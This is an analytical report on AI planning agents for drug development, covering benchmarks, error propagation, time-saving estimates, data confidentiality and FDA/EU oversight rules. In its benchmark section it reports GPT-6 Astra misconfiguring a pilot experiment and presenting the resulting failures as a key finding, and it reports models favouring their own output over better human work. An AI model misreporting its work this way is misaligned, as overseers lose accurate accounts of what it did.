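Orchestra argued that faster research would increase the need for coordination. The best evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

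In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a survey of scientists in which about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a smaller one. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it covered many fields besides medicine.

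These results support part of Orchestra's argument, since a company with more hypotheses to test may send more work to CROs. But a backlog of untested ideas is mainly due to a shortage of laboratory capacity, which a scheduling agent can't add. It can help a company use its existing capacity better, for instance by identifying a slot freed by a canceled study. Robots may add some capacity, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate.

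Checking the AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. Project managers would also lose time checking an agent's edits to their plans, and they would have to do it in their busiest weeks.

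OpenAI's own research also points to bottlenecks. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use a special ChatGPT plan. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the researchers caution that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain slow. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, which the Google survey did not find to be the bottleneck.

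The later a drug is in development, the more its progress depends on clinics. Applied Clinical Trials' *$500,000 Lost a Day* (2026) argues that no AI discovery tool can fix a trial that clinics run badly. Orchestra's agents may do better because they are not discovery tools, but they work mainly from the sponsor's records. An agent might find that a clinic has enrolled nobody for a month, but someone would still have to call the clinic to find out why.

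### How agents perform in tests

Agents have already read very large amounts of material for drug research. In *The Virtual Biotech*, Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents organized like a drug company's research department. One agent acts as chief scientific officer. It divides a question among agents that specialize in fields such as genetics, chemistry and clinical data, then combines their answers. Zou co-wrote the paper.

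In one demonstration, more than 37,000 agents recorded the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials in a standard form and linked them to biological data about each drug's target. The system then looked for target features associated with success. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *The Virtual Biotech*, a summary of the paper, drugs aimed at genes specific to certain cell types were 40% more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2 and 48% more likely to reach phase 4, and they had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

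Reading all the trials at ten minutes each would take one person more than four years of full-time work, so the agents clearly saved labor. But they extracted and analyzed data from historical trial records. They did not manage a drug program, which can involve answering a waiting supplier or deciding whether to give up a production slot.

Mistakes also do less harm in a study like this than in a drug program. If the agents misread 10% of the outcomes at random (a hypothetical rate), a strong pattern across tens of thousands of trials would weaken but probably still show up. A drug program may have only one toxicity report for its first trial, and an agent that misreads it can disrupt the whole schedule.

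Other agents help plan trials. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design* describes EmulatRx, a system of five agents that exchange information, identify problems in a proposed trial and revise their recommendations. EmulatRx is closer to the work Coefficient was planning than to Orchestra's. It could save time if it prevents sponsors from starting trials that they later have to redesign, but showing this would require following real trials for years.

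The tests most relevant to Orchestra involve ordinary office work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

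A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that, among newer models, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. They also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which would be a problem in an agent that advises a manager on whether to change a plan.

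In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. An agent scheduling a drug program could make a similar mistake if it can't open a CRO's file and reports that the CRO has made no progress.

Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This suggests that an agent should be fairly good at finding a new delivery date in an email and worse at judging from a long scientific report whether a program has reached a milestone. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. Orchestra's customers might also adopt agents gradually, starting with the tasks that are easiest to check.

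ORGWorld is probably the closest public test to a project manager's job. It simulates nine-hour workdays in which a model's responsibilities change and it must follow an organization's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). If each day's result were independent, even Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a workweek only 16% of the time.

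A real product could do better than these scores suggest, because Orchestra's agents have a narrower job, ordinary code can do the scheduling arithmetic, and a person can correct a mistake before the next day. The models are also improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a test of freelance projects, the share AI completed to a client's standard rose from 2.5% when the test came out to 15.8% with Fable 5, an earlier model than Fable 5.2. Many of those projects are in design, video and architecture, so the rise is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how well they can schedule drug development.

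### How a small mistake spreads

An agent's mistake does more harm when other work depends on it. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) describes a chemistry agent dealing with the routine question of whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee warns that such an error can affect which tools an agent uses next, what evidence it considers and what people decide as a result.

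To see how this could affect a schedule, suppose an agent wrongly reports no known liver risk. This example is invented and does not describe the rest of Mukherjee's case. A second agent drafts a toxicity study without extra liver tests, a third gets a quote for the shorter study, and a fourth schedules the first trial two weeks earlier. The last three agents have done their jobs correctly, and the project manager sees a cheaper, faster plan. Correcting the first answer won't be enough, because someone also has to change the study design, the quote and the trial's start date.

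IPT's *Agentic AI Systems* points out that in a chain of automated steps, no expert is positioned to catch an error. It also warns that scientific data often lack details that determine whether something works, such as the manufacturing conditions that separate a usable batch from a failed one. An agent that reads every available record will still miss any details that were left out.

Human review reduces the risk, but it takes time. If a program receives 50 supplier documents a week and an agent misreads 2% of them (both invented figures), the plan gains about one error a week. A manager who spends a minute comparing each document with the plan needs 50 minutes to check them all. Checking only the five or so changes that move the end date would take about five minutes, but the manager would miss any case where the agent should have moved the date and didn't.

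### How much time could agents save?

A simple formula gives a rough estimate. If a program lasts T years, a share c of that time is avoidable waiting on the critical path, and agents remove a fraction r of this waiting, then

time saved = T × c × r.

If avoidable waiting makes up 10% of a 12-year program and agents remove half of it, they save 12 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months. If it makes up 30%, they save 1.8 years. The table gives the saving in years for other values.

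| Avoidable waiting on the critical path (c) | Agents remove 10% of it | Agents remove 25% | Agents remove 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the program | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 30% of the program | 0.36 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 50% of the program | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Nobody has measured c. The bottom row is close to Kleiner Perkins's unsourced claim about "white space" outside the laboratory. The IQVIA Institute reported that the gap between trials grew by three months, which is about 2% of 12 years. That covers only the growth in one kind of gap, so c is probably higher, though by an unknown amount.

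The value of r depends on why a program is waiting. In the earlier example of a failed batch, an agent that spotted the manufacturer's unread message would have saved one of five weeks of waiting. If all five weeks were avoidable, r was 0.2 in that case. To remove half of all avoidable waiting, agents would have to prevent many delays that better information alone doesn't fix.

The formula can also overstate the time saved because a second chain of tasks may become the critical path. Suppose manufacturing takes 12 months, including four of avoidable waiting, while toxicology takes 11 months with none. If agents remove half of the waiting, manufacturing finishes in 10 months, but the program still has to wait 11 months for toxicology, so it saves one month instead of two. The formula also leaves out delays that agents cause. If an agent wrongly reports that a batch is late, the company could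 give up a trial slot and wait months for the next one.

Novartis's chief executive expects AI to cut drug development from 12 years to 8 within a decade, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Health & biomed*. That would require c × r to equal one-third. With r at 0.5, avoidable waiting would have to take up two-thirds of the program, which is hard to believe given how long trials and regulatory review take. The forecast makes sense only if AI also shortens the scientific and clinical work.

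A sponsor could reasonably buy the agents even if they save only a little time. At $500,000 in sales a day, saving seven months is worth about $110 million for a drug that wins approval. Combining the older preclinical success rate with Citeline's newer rates gives a candidate entering preclinical study roughly a 4.6% chance of approval, so the expected gain is about $5 million in sales. The costs of making and selling the drug and the long wait for revenue would reduce that gain, but what remains might easily exceed the price of planning software.

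### Faster programs can still fail

Saving time doesn't make a drug more likely to work. A drug that doesn't help patients will fail its phase 2 trial even if the vials arrive sooner. At the newer success rates, about seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 win approval. If agents shorten every program by 5%, about seven will still win approval, a little earlier.

Failures also come sooner, so the company can stop spending on a failed candidate and move its staff to another one earlier. If it always ran the same number of programs at once, it could start about 5% more of them over the long run and might get 5% more approvals, provided it had enough money and good candidates for the extra programs. Each candidate's success rate would be the same as before.

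Better decisions could do much more. *The Virtual Biotech* found that drugs aimed at cell-type-specific genes were 48% more likely to reach phase 4, the stage after approval. If a company could raise a phase 1 drug's chance of approval by the same proportion, from 6.7% to 9.9%, it would need about 10 candidates for each approval instead of 15. That may well be too optimistic, because the finding is a correlation, such targets may differ in other ways, and a company can't change the target of a drug already in a trial. But even a third of that improvement would yield about 16% more approvals from the same candidates.

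Orchestra's agents might improve some decisions by showing the program leader a worrying result before the company commits to an expensive trial. This would save money, but it would not make the drug work. The agents could also make decisions worse if managers treat the earliest finish date as the goal and skip a useful experiment to meet it.

Speed alone could save a good drug when a company is running out of money. Suppose a biotech has enough cash for 18 months and expects its phase 2 result in month 20. If agents bring the result forward by three months, investors can see it before the cash runs out. Without agents, a drug that works might never get another trial. For a small company, this may be a better reason to use agents than sales a decade away.

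### What a fair trial would measure

Customer stories can't establish how much time the software saves. Kleiner Perkins reports that a customer of Convoke, a startup it backed, prepared a regulatory submission a month faster. That would bring the drug forward by a month only if everything else was ready. A company may also buy planning software because its program is in trouble, and a program at its worst point will often recover somewhat without help. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of the software.

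A fair trial would randomly assign drug programs to either agents or conventional planning software. Both groups should have the same access to supplier data. Otherwise the trial might measure the benefit of getting reports on time, which doesn't require AI. The comparison group could also receive the price of the agents to spend on extra project management, since companies could buy that instead. Some companies might prefer to reduce the number of handoffs. Quotient Sciences, for example, sells a service that combines manufacturing and clinical testing under one project manager.

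The main result should be the number of days between two fixed events, such as choosing a drug candidate and treating the first patient. The researchers would have to include canceled programs, because leaving out the programs with the worst problems could make the agents look faster than they are. Starting a trial sooner doesn't help if rushed manufacturing work later stops it, so the researchers should also record failed batches, FDA objections, wrong changes to plans and missed warnings. They should also count the hours that staff spend checking the agents.

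Such a trial would need many programs because their lengths vary so much. Suppose the time from candidate to first patient has a standard deviation of six months, and agents save two. With the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level), the number of programs needed in each group is about

15.7 × (6 ÷ 2)² = 141,

or 282 in total. Orchestra's dozens of design partners could not have supplied that many, and even OpenAI might have trouble recruiting them.

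A smaller trial could measure how long each handoff takes, from when a supplier reports a problem to when the sponsor responds. If the standard deviation is five days and agents save one day per handoff, the same formula gives 392 handoffs per group. At 20 handoffs per program, each group would need about 20 programs, or somewhat more because handoffs in the same program tend to take similar amounts of time. The trial would produce results within months. It would show whether agents speed up responses, but not whether programs reach their first patient sooner.

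OpenAI could start with an even cheaper test on finished programs. It could give the agents only the documents that existed on a certain date, ask them which tasks would be late, and compare their answers with the project managers' forecasts from that time and with what happened. The agents would not affect anyone's treatment, and a few dozen old programs might contain hundreds of delays. The test would miss whatever managers learned by phone and never wrote down, but it would show how often the agents raise useful warnings and how often false ones.

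## Who controls the data and who answers for decisions

To test agents on finished programs, OpenAI would have to persuade drug companies to hand over years of schedules, supplier reports and contracts. Companies guard these records closely, and an agent that manages a live program needs current versions of all of them.

### What the records reveal

A schedule shows when a company expects its trial results and when it will apply for approval. A rival with a similar drug could use those dates to speed up its own trial or sign up the best clinics first. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, news of a ten-week delay may move its share price, and anyone who trades on that news before it is public risks breaking insider-trading law. According to OpenAI's *Service terms*, a customer's own administrators may be able to read and share what colleagues put into ChatGPT Enterprise, so the company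 has to count them among the people who may have inside information.

A failed batch suggests that a drug is hard to make, which weakens the company's position with investors or a possible buyer. The report on the failure may also describe the manufacturing process in detail, including steps the company left out of its patents to prevent copying.

Contracts with suppliers contain prices, delivery dates and the terms on which either side can leave. They often require the sponsor to keep the supplier's information secret, so a biotech may have no right to share its CDMO contract with a software company. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required customers to promise that they had all the rights needed to supply their data, and to cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone else brought a claim over it. A biotech that uploaded the contract without permission could have had to pay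 for the CDMO's claims against both companies.

An AI supplier would learn much more from hundreds of programs than from one, including what a rat study really costs, which plants deliver late and how often a first batch fails. Customers would benefit too, because forecasts are better when they use actual delivery times instead of quoted ones.

But customers can deduce each other's data from pooled figures. Suppose only two customers use a plant, and the software shows that its batches are six weeks late on average. A customer whose own batch was two weeks late can work out that the other's was ten weeks late. The supplier could withhold any average based on fewer than ten customers, but many specialist plants would never have that many.

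### OpenAI's terms for business data

In its enterprise privacy commitments, updated on January 8, 2026, OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default. Customers own their inputs and outputs, and they choose which internal sources to connect. They can still agree to training. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a condition that the customer must have "explicitly opted in".

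Apart from training, the May 2025 agreement let OpenAI use customer content to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Approved GPT-Rosalind customers could face more scrutiny than users of an ordinary chatbot because OpenAI monitors them for signs of weapons work, and those checks may extend to unpublished research. OpenAI could also use customer feedback without restriction, so it would be safer for a project manager to leave a drug's name out of a bug report.

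Short retention periods protect secrets but don't suit planning software well. OpenAI normally deletes data sent through its API after 30 days, while a drug program lasts a decade. A language model can discard a supplier's email after processing it, but the planning software has to keep the plan and the sentence that justified each change. OpenAI announced a zero data retention option in 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, a vendor's blog. That option would probably help with the email but not with the plan.

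Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI would delete a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law required it to keep the content or the customer had agreed otherwise. US manufacturing rules require companies to keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires. A company that kept its only explanation of a decision in the planning software would have to export it before OpenAI deleted it.

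A customer could recover little if something went wrong. The May 2025 agreement generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. If a biotech paid $100,000 a year and an agent's mistake cost it $600,000 in wasted animal studies, it could recover at most $100,000. It might recover nothing, because the agreement also made customers solely responsible for checking the output. For a breach of confidentiality, such as a leak, the customer could claim lost profits, which it could not do for most other failures, but the same cap applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately.

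Caps like this are common in business software, and a supplier that charges $100,000 can't insure a billion-dollar drug. Still, the promise of confidentiality is worth less money than a biotech might assume.

### Do the terms cover Orchestra's customers?

The January privacy commitments don't list GPT-Rosalind or Orchestra among the products they cover. They predate both GPT-Rosalind and the acquisition. They do list ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, so they probably apply to GPT-Rosalind when a company uses it through either one.

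The current services agreement, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is broader. It covers the API, several versions of ChatGPT and "other services for customers who are businesses and developers" (as quoted in ConductAtlas, 2026). That wording would cover a planning tool within Rosalind.

OpenAI's no-training promise doesn't automatically cover companies that signed up with Orchestra before the sale. The terms in their old contracts on training, deletion and sharing data with a new owner probably still apply. A design partner may have signed only a short confidentiality agreement. These customers should find out whether Orchestra was allowed to use their data to improve its product, because OpenAI may have inherited that right. They should also ask for the no-training promise in writing before they move to a new product.

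Protection for customer data could be weakest at first. OpenAI's service terms, updated on November 13, offer previews and beta products "as-is", with no promise that customer content will be secure. The May 2025 agreement also stated that such products had not undergone the same security measures and audits as finished ones. If Orchestra's agents first appear in Rosalind Workbench, which is still a preview, a cautious customer would test them on an old or invented program.

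### Friar's remarks on sharing in discoveries

Some drug companies may worry more about OpenAI claiming a share of a drug than about leaks. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, prompted that concern in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 18, 2026). She predicted that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to results would "share in the value created" as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery.

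At Davos that month, Friar suggested that OpenAI could take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology, according to The Information. The article's headline said that OpenAI planned to take a cut of customers' discoveries.

OpenAI quickly narrowed the claim. Kevin Weil, who worked on its science program, said Friar had meant licensing partnerships that large organizations had shown interest in. "That's not something we're doing today," Weil wrote in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Any future deal would be a separate agreement with a company and would not affect individual users.

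On February 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" from what it discovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He also said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

OpenAI's standard terms are consistent with Weil's reply. In the version that ConductAtlas captured in August 2026, OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the output to the customer. OpenAI would need a separate agreement with the customer to get a share of a drug.

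It is unclear whether anyone would accept OpenAI's offer. In *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, Albergotti (2026) compares it to giving Stephen King free Microsoft Word in return for a share of his next book. He argues that clinical trials delay new medicines more than discovery does, and that drugs designed with AI have done better in phase 1 trials but are no more likely to win approval.

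That is a good argument against a large royalty, but a small one might tempt a biotech that is short of cash. Suppose OpenAI took 1% of sales. A drug that sells $500,000 a day, the average in the Tufts research, would earn it about $1.8 million a year. With a 4.6% chance of approval, the expected royalty on a candidate entering preclinical study would be about $84,000 for each year of sales, starting about a decade later. A founder with 18 months of money left might readily accept that in exchange for free software now. A large drug maker that later wanted to buy the company might object to OpenAI's claim on the drug's sales.

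Royalties make less sense for Orchestra's agents, since nobody can show that a drug exists because of better scheduling. OpenAI could charge for each week saved instead, but the two sides would have to agree on how long the program would otherwise have taken. If the agents wrote the original plan, a pessimistic first estimate would increase OpenAI's fee.

### One supplier for rival companies

OpenAI works with companies that compete with one another, including Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, which both sell insulin. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development* lists earlier agreements with Moderna, Sanofi and Formation Bio.

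OpenAI also works with companies that sell services to drug makers. Thermo Fisher, which owns a large CRO and an equipment business, is using OpenAI's technology in its operations, products and services. A biotech and its CRO could therefore both use OpenAI's agents while negotiating a price. If the CRO would accept $900,000 and the biotech would pay $1.2 million, anyone who could read both accounts would know how far each side would move on price.

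Law firms and cloud providers also serve rivals, and customers accept this because the supplier keeps their files apart and has little to gain from mixing them. A royalty on a customer's drug would give OpenAI a reason to use one customer's information to help another. Suppose two biotechs want the same free slot at a contract manufacturer (CDMO), both use OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI is owed a royalty on one of their drugs. If that biotech gets the slot, the other will wonder whether OpenAI favored its rival, even if it lost the slot because its own project manager replied a day late.

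OpenAI may also become a competitor to its customers. It plans to look for drug targets with PerturbAI, and a customer working on one of the same targets might not want OpenAI to know when its trial starts.

OpenAI's general reply, in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, is that a customer's data "always remains confidential, secure, and entirely owned by you". The May 2025 agreement backed this up by allowing OpenAI to use confidential information only to carry out the agreement. Using one biotech's schedule to decide whether to invest in another would therefore have been a breach.

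Customers would have difficulty finding out whether their data had leaked or influenced an OpenAI investment. OpenAI let them request an independent audit report once a year, but an audit of security controls wouldn't normally examine why OpenAI made an investment. Similar answers wouldn't prove a leak either, because two companies that ask one model about the same target may well get the same suggestion. OpenAI warned in the same agreement that other users might receive similar output.

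A company in this position could ask OpenAI to disclose any stake in a competing drug and to keep staff who work on OpenAI's own drug research away from customer accounts. Novo can probably get terms like these. Novo and OpenAI promised a strict data governance framework with human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A biotech with 15 employees will more likely have to accept the standard contract.

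### Reordering a schedule

OpenAI's service terms also make the customer responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do. These features can act and share content on a user's behalf. The customer decides what access and authority to give them and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. This section of the terms doesn't name Orchestra, but Orchestra's agents would fit the description. Drug regulation assigns responsibility in much the same way, although the person who must decide depends on the task.

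Moving a task in a plan is mostly a business decision that the program leader can make. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiencies, such as internal workflows and resource allocation, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

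An agent can cross that line just by changing a date. Booking a meeting room a week later is harmless, but moving a stability test from month 6 to month 7 changes the evidence on how long the drug keeps, and delaying a blood sample in a rat study could make the researchers miss a toxic effect. For animal safety studies that support an application, US rules require the study director to sign any change to the approved protocol and record the reason. The software should therefore mark which dates are only plans and which are part of a protocol, because both look the same in a schedule.

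For uses its draft guidance covers, the FDA proposes that companies judge risk by how much the AI's output counts compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company then tests the model in proportion to that risk. This approach also makes sense for scheduling agents, even where the guidance doesn't apply. The final wording could differ from the draft, so a company should check the current text before relying on the exclusion.

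### Drafting part of an IND

The FDA's draft guidance also excludes writing a regulatory submission from its scope, on the same condition. An agent may therefore summarize a toxicity report for the IND without the testing that the guidance would otherwise recommend.

The exclusion covers writing, but not necessarily evidence that the AI produces. An agent that summarizes a liver result a laboratory measured is drafting. But if it predicts that the drug will be safe for the liver and the sponsor uses the prediction to justify a dose, the AI is producing evidence about patient safety, and the guidance applies. The summary and the prediction could appear in the same paragraph, so the reviewer needs to know where each came from.

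The sponsor answers for the whole application. Its representative signs the form that accompanies the IND, which carries a warning that a willfully false statement is a crime. An honest mistake is not a crime, but the FDA can put the trial on hold if the application lacks the information the agency needs to judge the risks. A toxicologist should check the toxicity summary against the study report, and a chemist should check the manufacturing section. A regulatory manager who checks only that the sections agree could miss an error repeated in all of them.

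US rules let a sponsor transfer some of its duties to a CRO in writing, and the CRO then answers to the FDA for them. OpenAI could in principle offer to take on duties this way, but its current terms leave responsibility with the customer.

### Recommending release of a batch

Release is the most tightly regulated of these decisions. Under the US rule 21 CFR 211.22, a manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every drug product. The unit also checks production records for errors and makes sure that any errors were fully investigated. It is responsible for products another company makes under contract, so a sponsor can't leave the decision entirely to its CDMO.

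The rule covers marketed drugs and those in later trials. The FDA exempted most phase 1 material from these detailed rules in 2008, but still asks companies in its guidance to make someone responsible for quality and release. In a very small company, that person may also have helped make the drug.

The European Union requires a named individual, called a Qualified Person, to certify that the manufacturer made and checked each batch according to GMP and the drug's marketing authorization. For a drug in a trial, the trial's approved documents take the place of the marketing authorization. The Qualified Person must have a relevant scientific education and practical experience. They may rely on colleagues' tests and reports but can't delegate the certification to a colleague or to software.

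In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a new AI section of its GMP guidelines. The draft accepts models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use generative AI or large language models in critical GMP applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For less critical work, it allows them if qualified staff take responsibility for the output.

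Under that draft, an agent could probably collect batch records and find the relevant specification. Recommending the batch's release looks much more like a critical use, even if a Qualified Person makes the final decision, because the recommendation might determine the outcome. The Commission took comments until October 2025, and a company should check whether a final version has changed which uses are allowed. The US has no equivalent ban, but an American quality unit that approved a batch on an agent's recommendation would still have to show an inspector that it had reviewed the records.

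The draft annex may be too strict. A language model that reads 300 pages might detect a missing signature that a tired person overlooks, which would benefit patients. It is safest to use the model to search for problems, but not to confirm that there are none.

### When a person's approval is a real check

Orchestra's agents leave the final decision to people, and regulators want much the same. How much this protects anyone depends on what the person making the decision knows and has time to do.

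Suppose an agent reads a 300-page batch record and reports three deviations from the approved process. If the Qualified Person has only an hour before the courier arrives, they will probably read those three deviations and little else, so they would miss a fourth that the agent overlooked. With a day, they could also read the critical steps themselves and sample pages where the agent found nothing.

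A manager can have a good track record without paying attention. If an agent makes 500 changes to plans in a month and 2% are wrong, a manager who approves everything will be right 490 times. The company could test whether managers are checking the changes by planting 20 false ones in a copy of the plan. A manager who catches 18 would probably also stop most of the ten real errors, but one who catches only six would let about seven through and probably needs fewer changes to review or more time for each.

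Managers also choose from the options that an agent gives them. After the failed batch described earlier, an agent might offer only an immediate repeat, at the same CDMO or at another. The manager could compare these options carefully and choose freely, yet never consider waiting four weeks to find out what went wrong, even though waiting was slightly faster on average. One remedy is to ask the chemists, before anyone opens the agent's list, what they would do. Another is to make the agent show the options it rejected and explain why.

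Knowing that a rejection would delay a trial can also bias a decision about quality. A program leader needs to know that rejecting a batch will postpone the trial by ten weeks, but the person deciding whether the batch is safe to use does not need to know this first. Showing the delay next to the "reject" button gives the quality staff a reason to hope that a doubtful result is a testing error. It would be better for the software to show them the test results and production records first, and the effect on the schedule only after they have recorded their decision.

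Small biotechs will find this hardest. Many have no full-time quality staff and hire a consultant for a few days a month. That consultant would be tempted to rely on the agent's summary to catch up. The biotech should give the consultant direct access to the CDMO's records and pay for enough time to read them.
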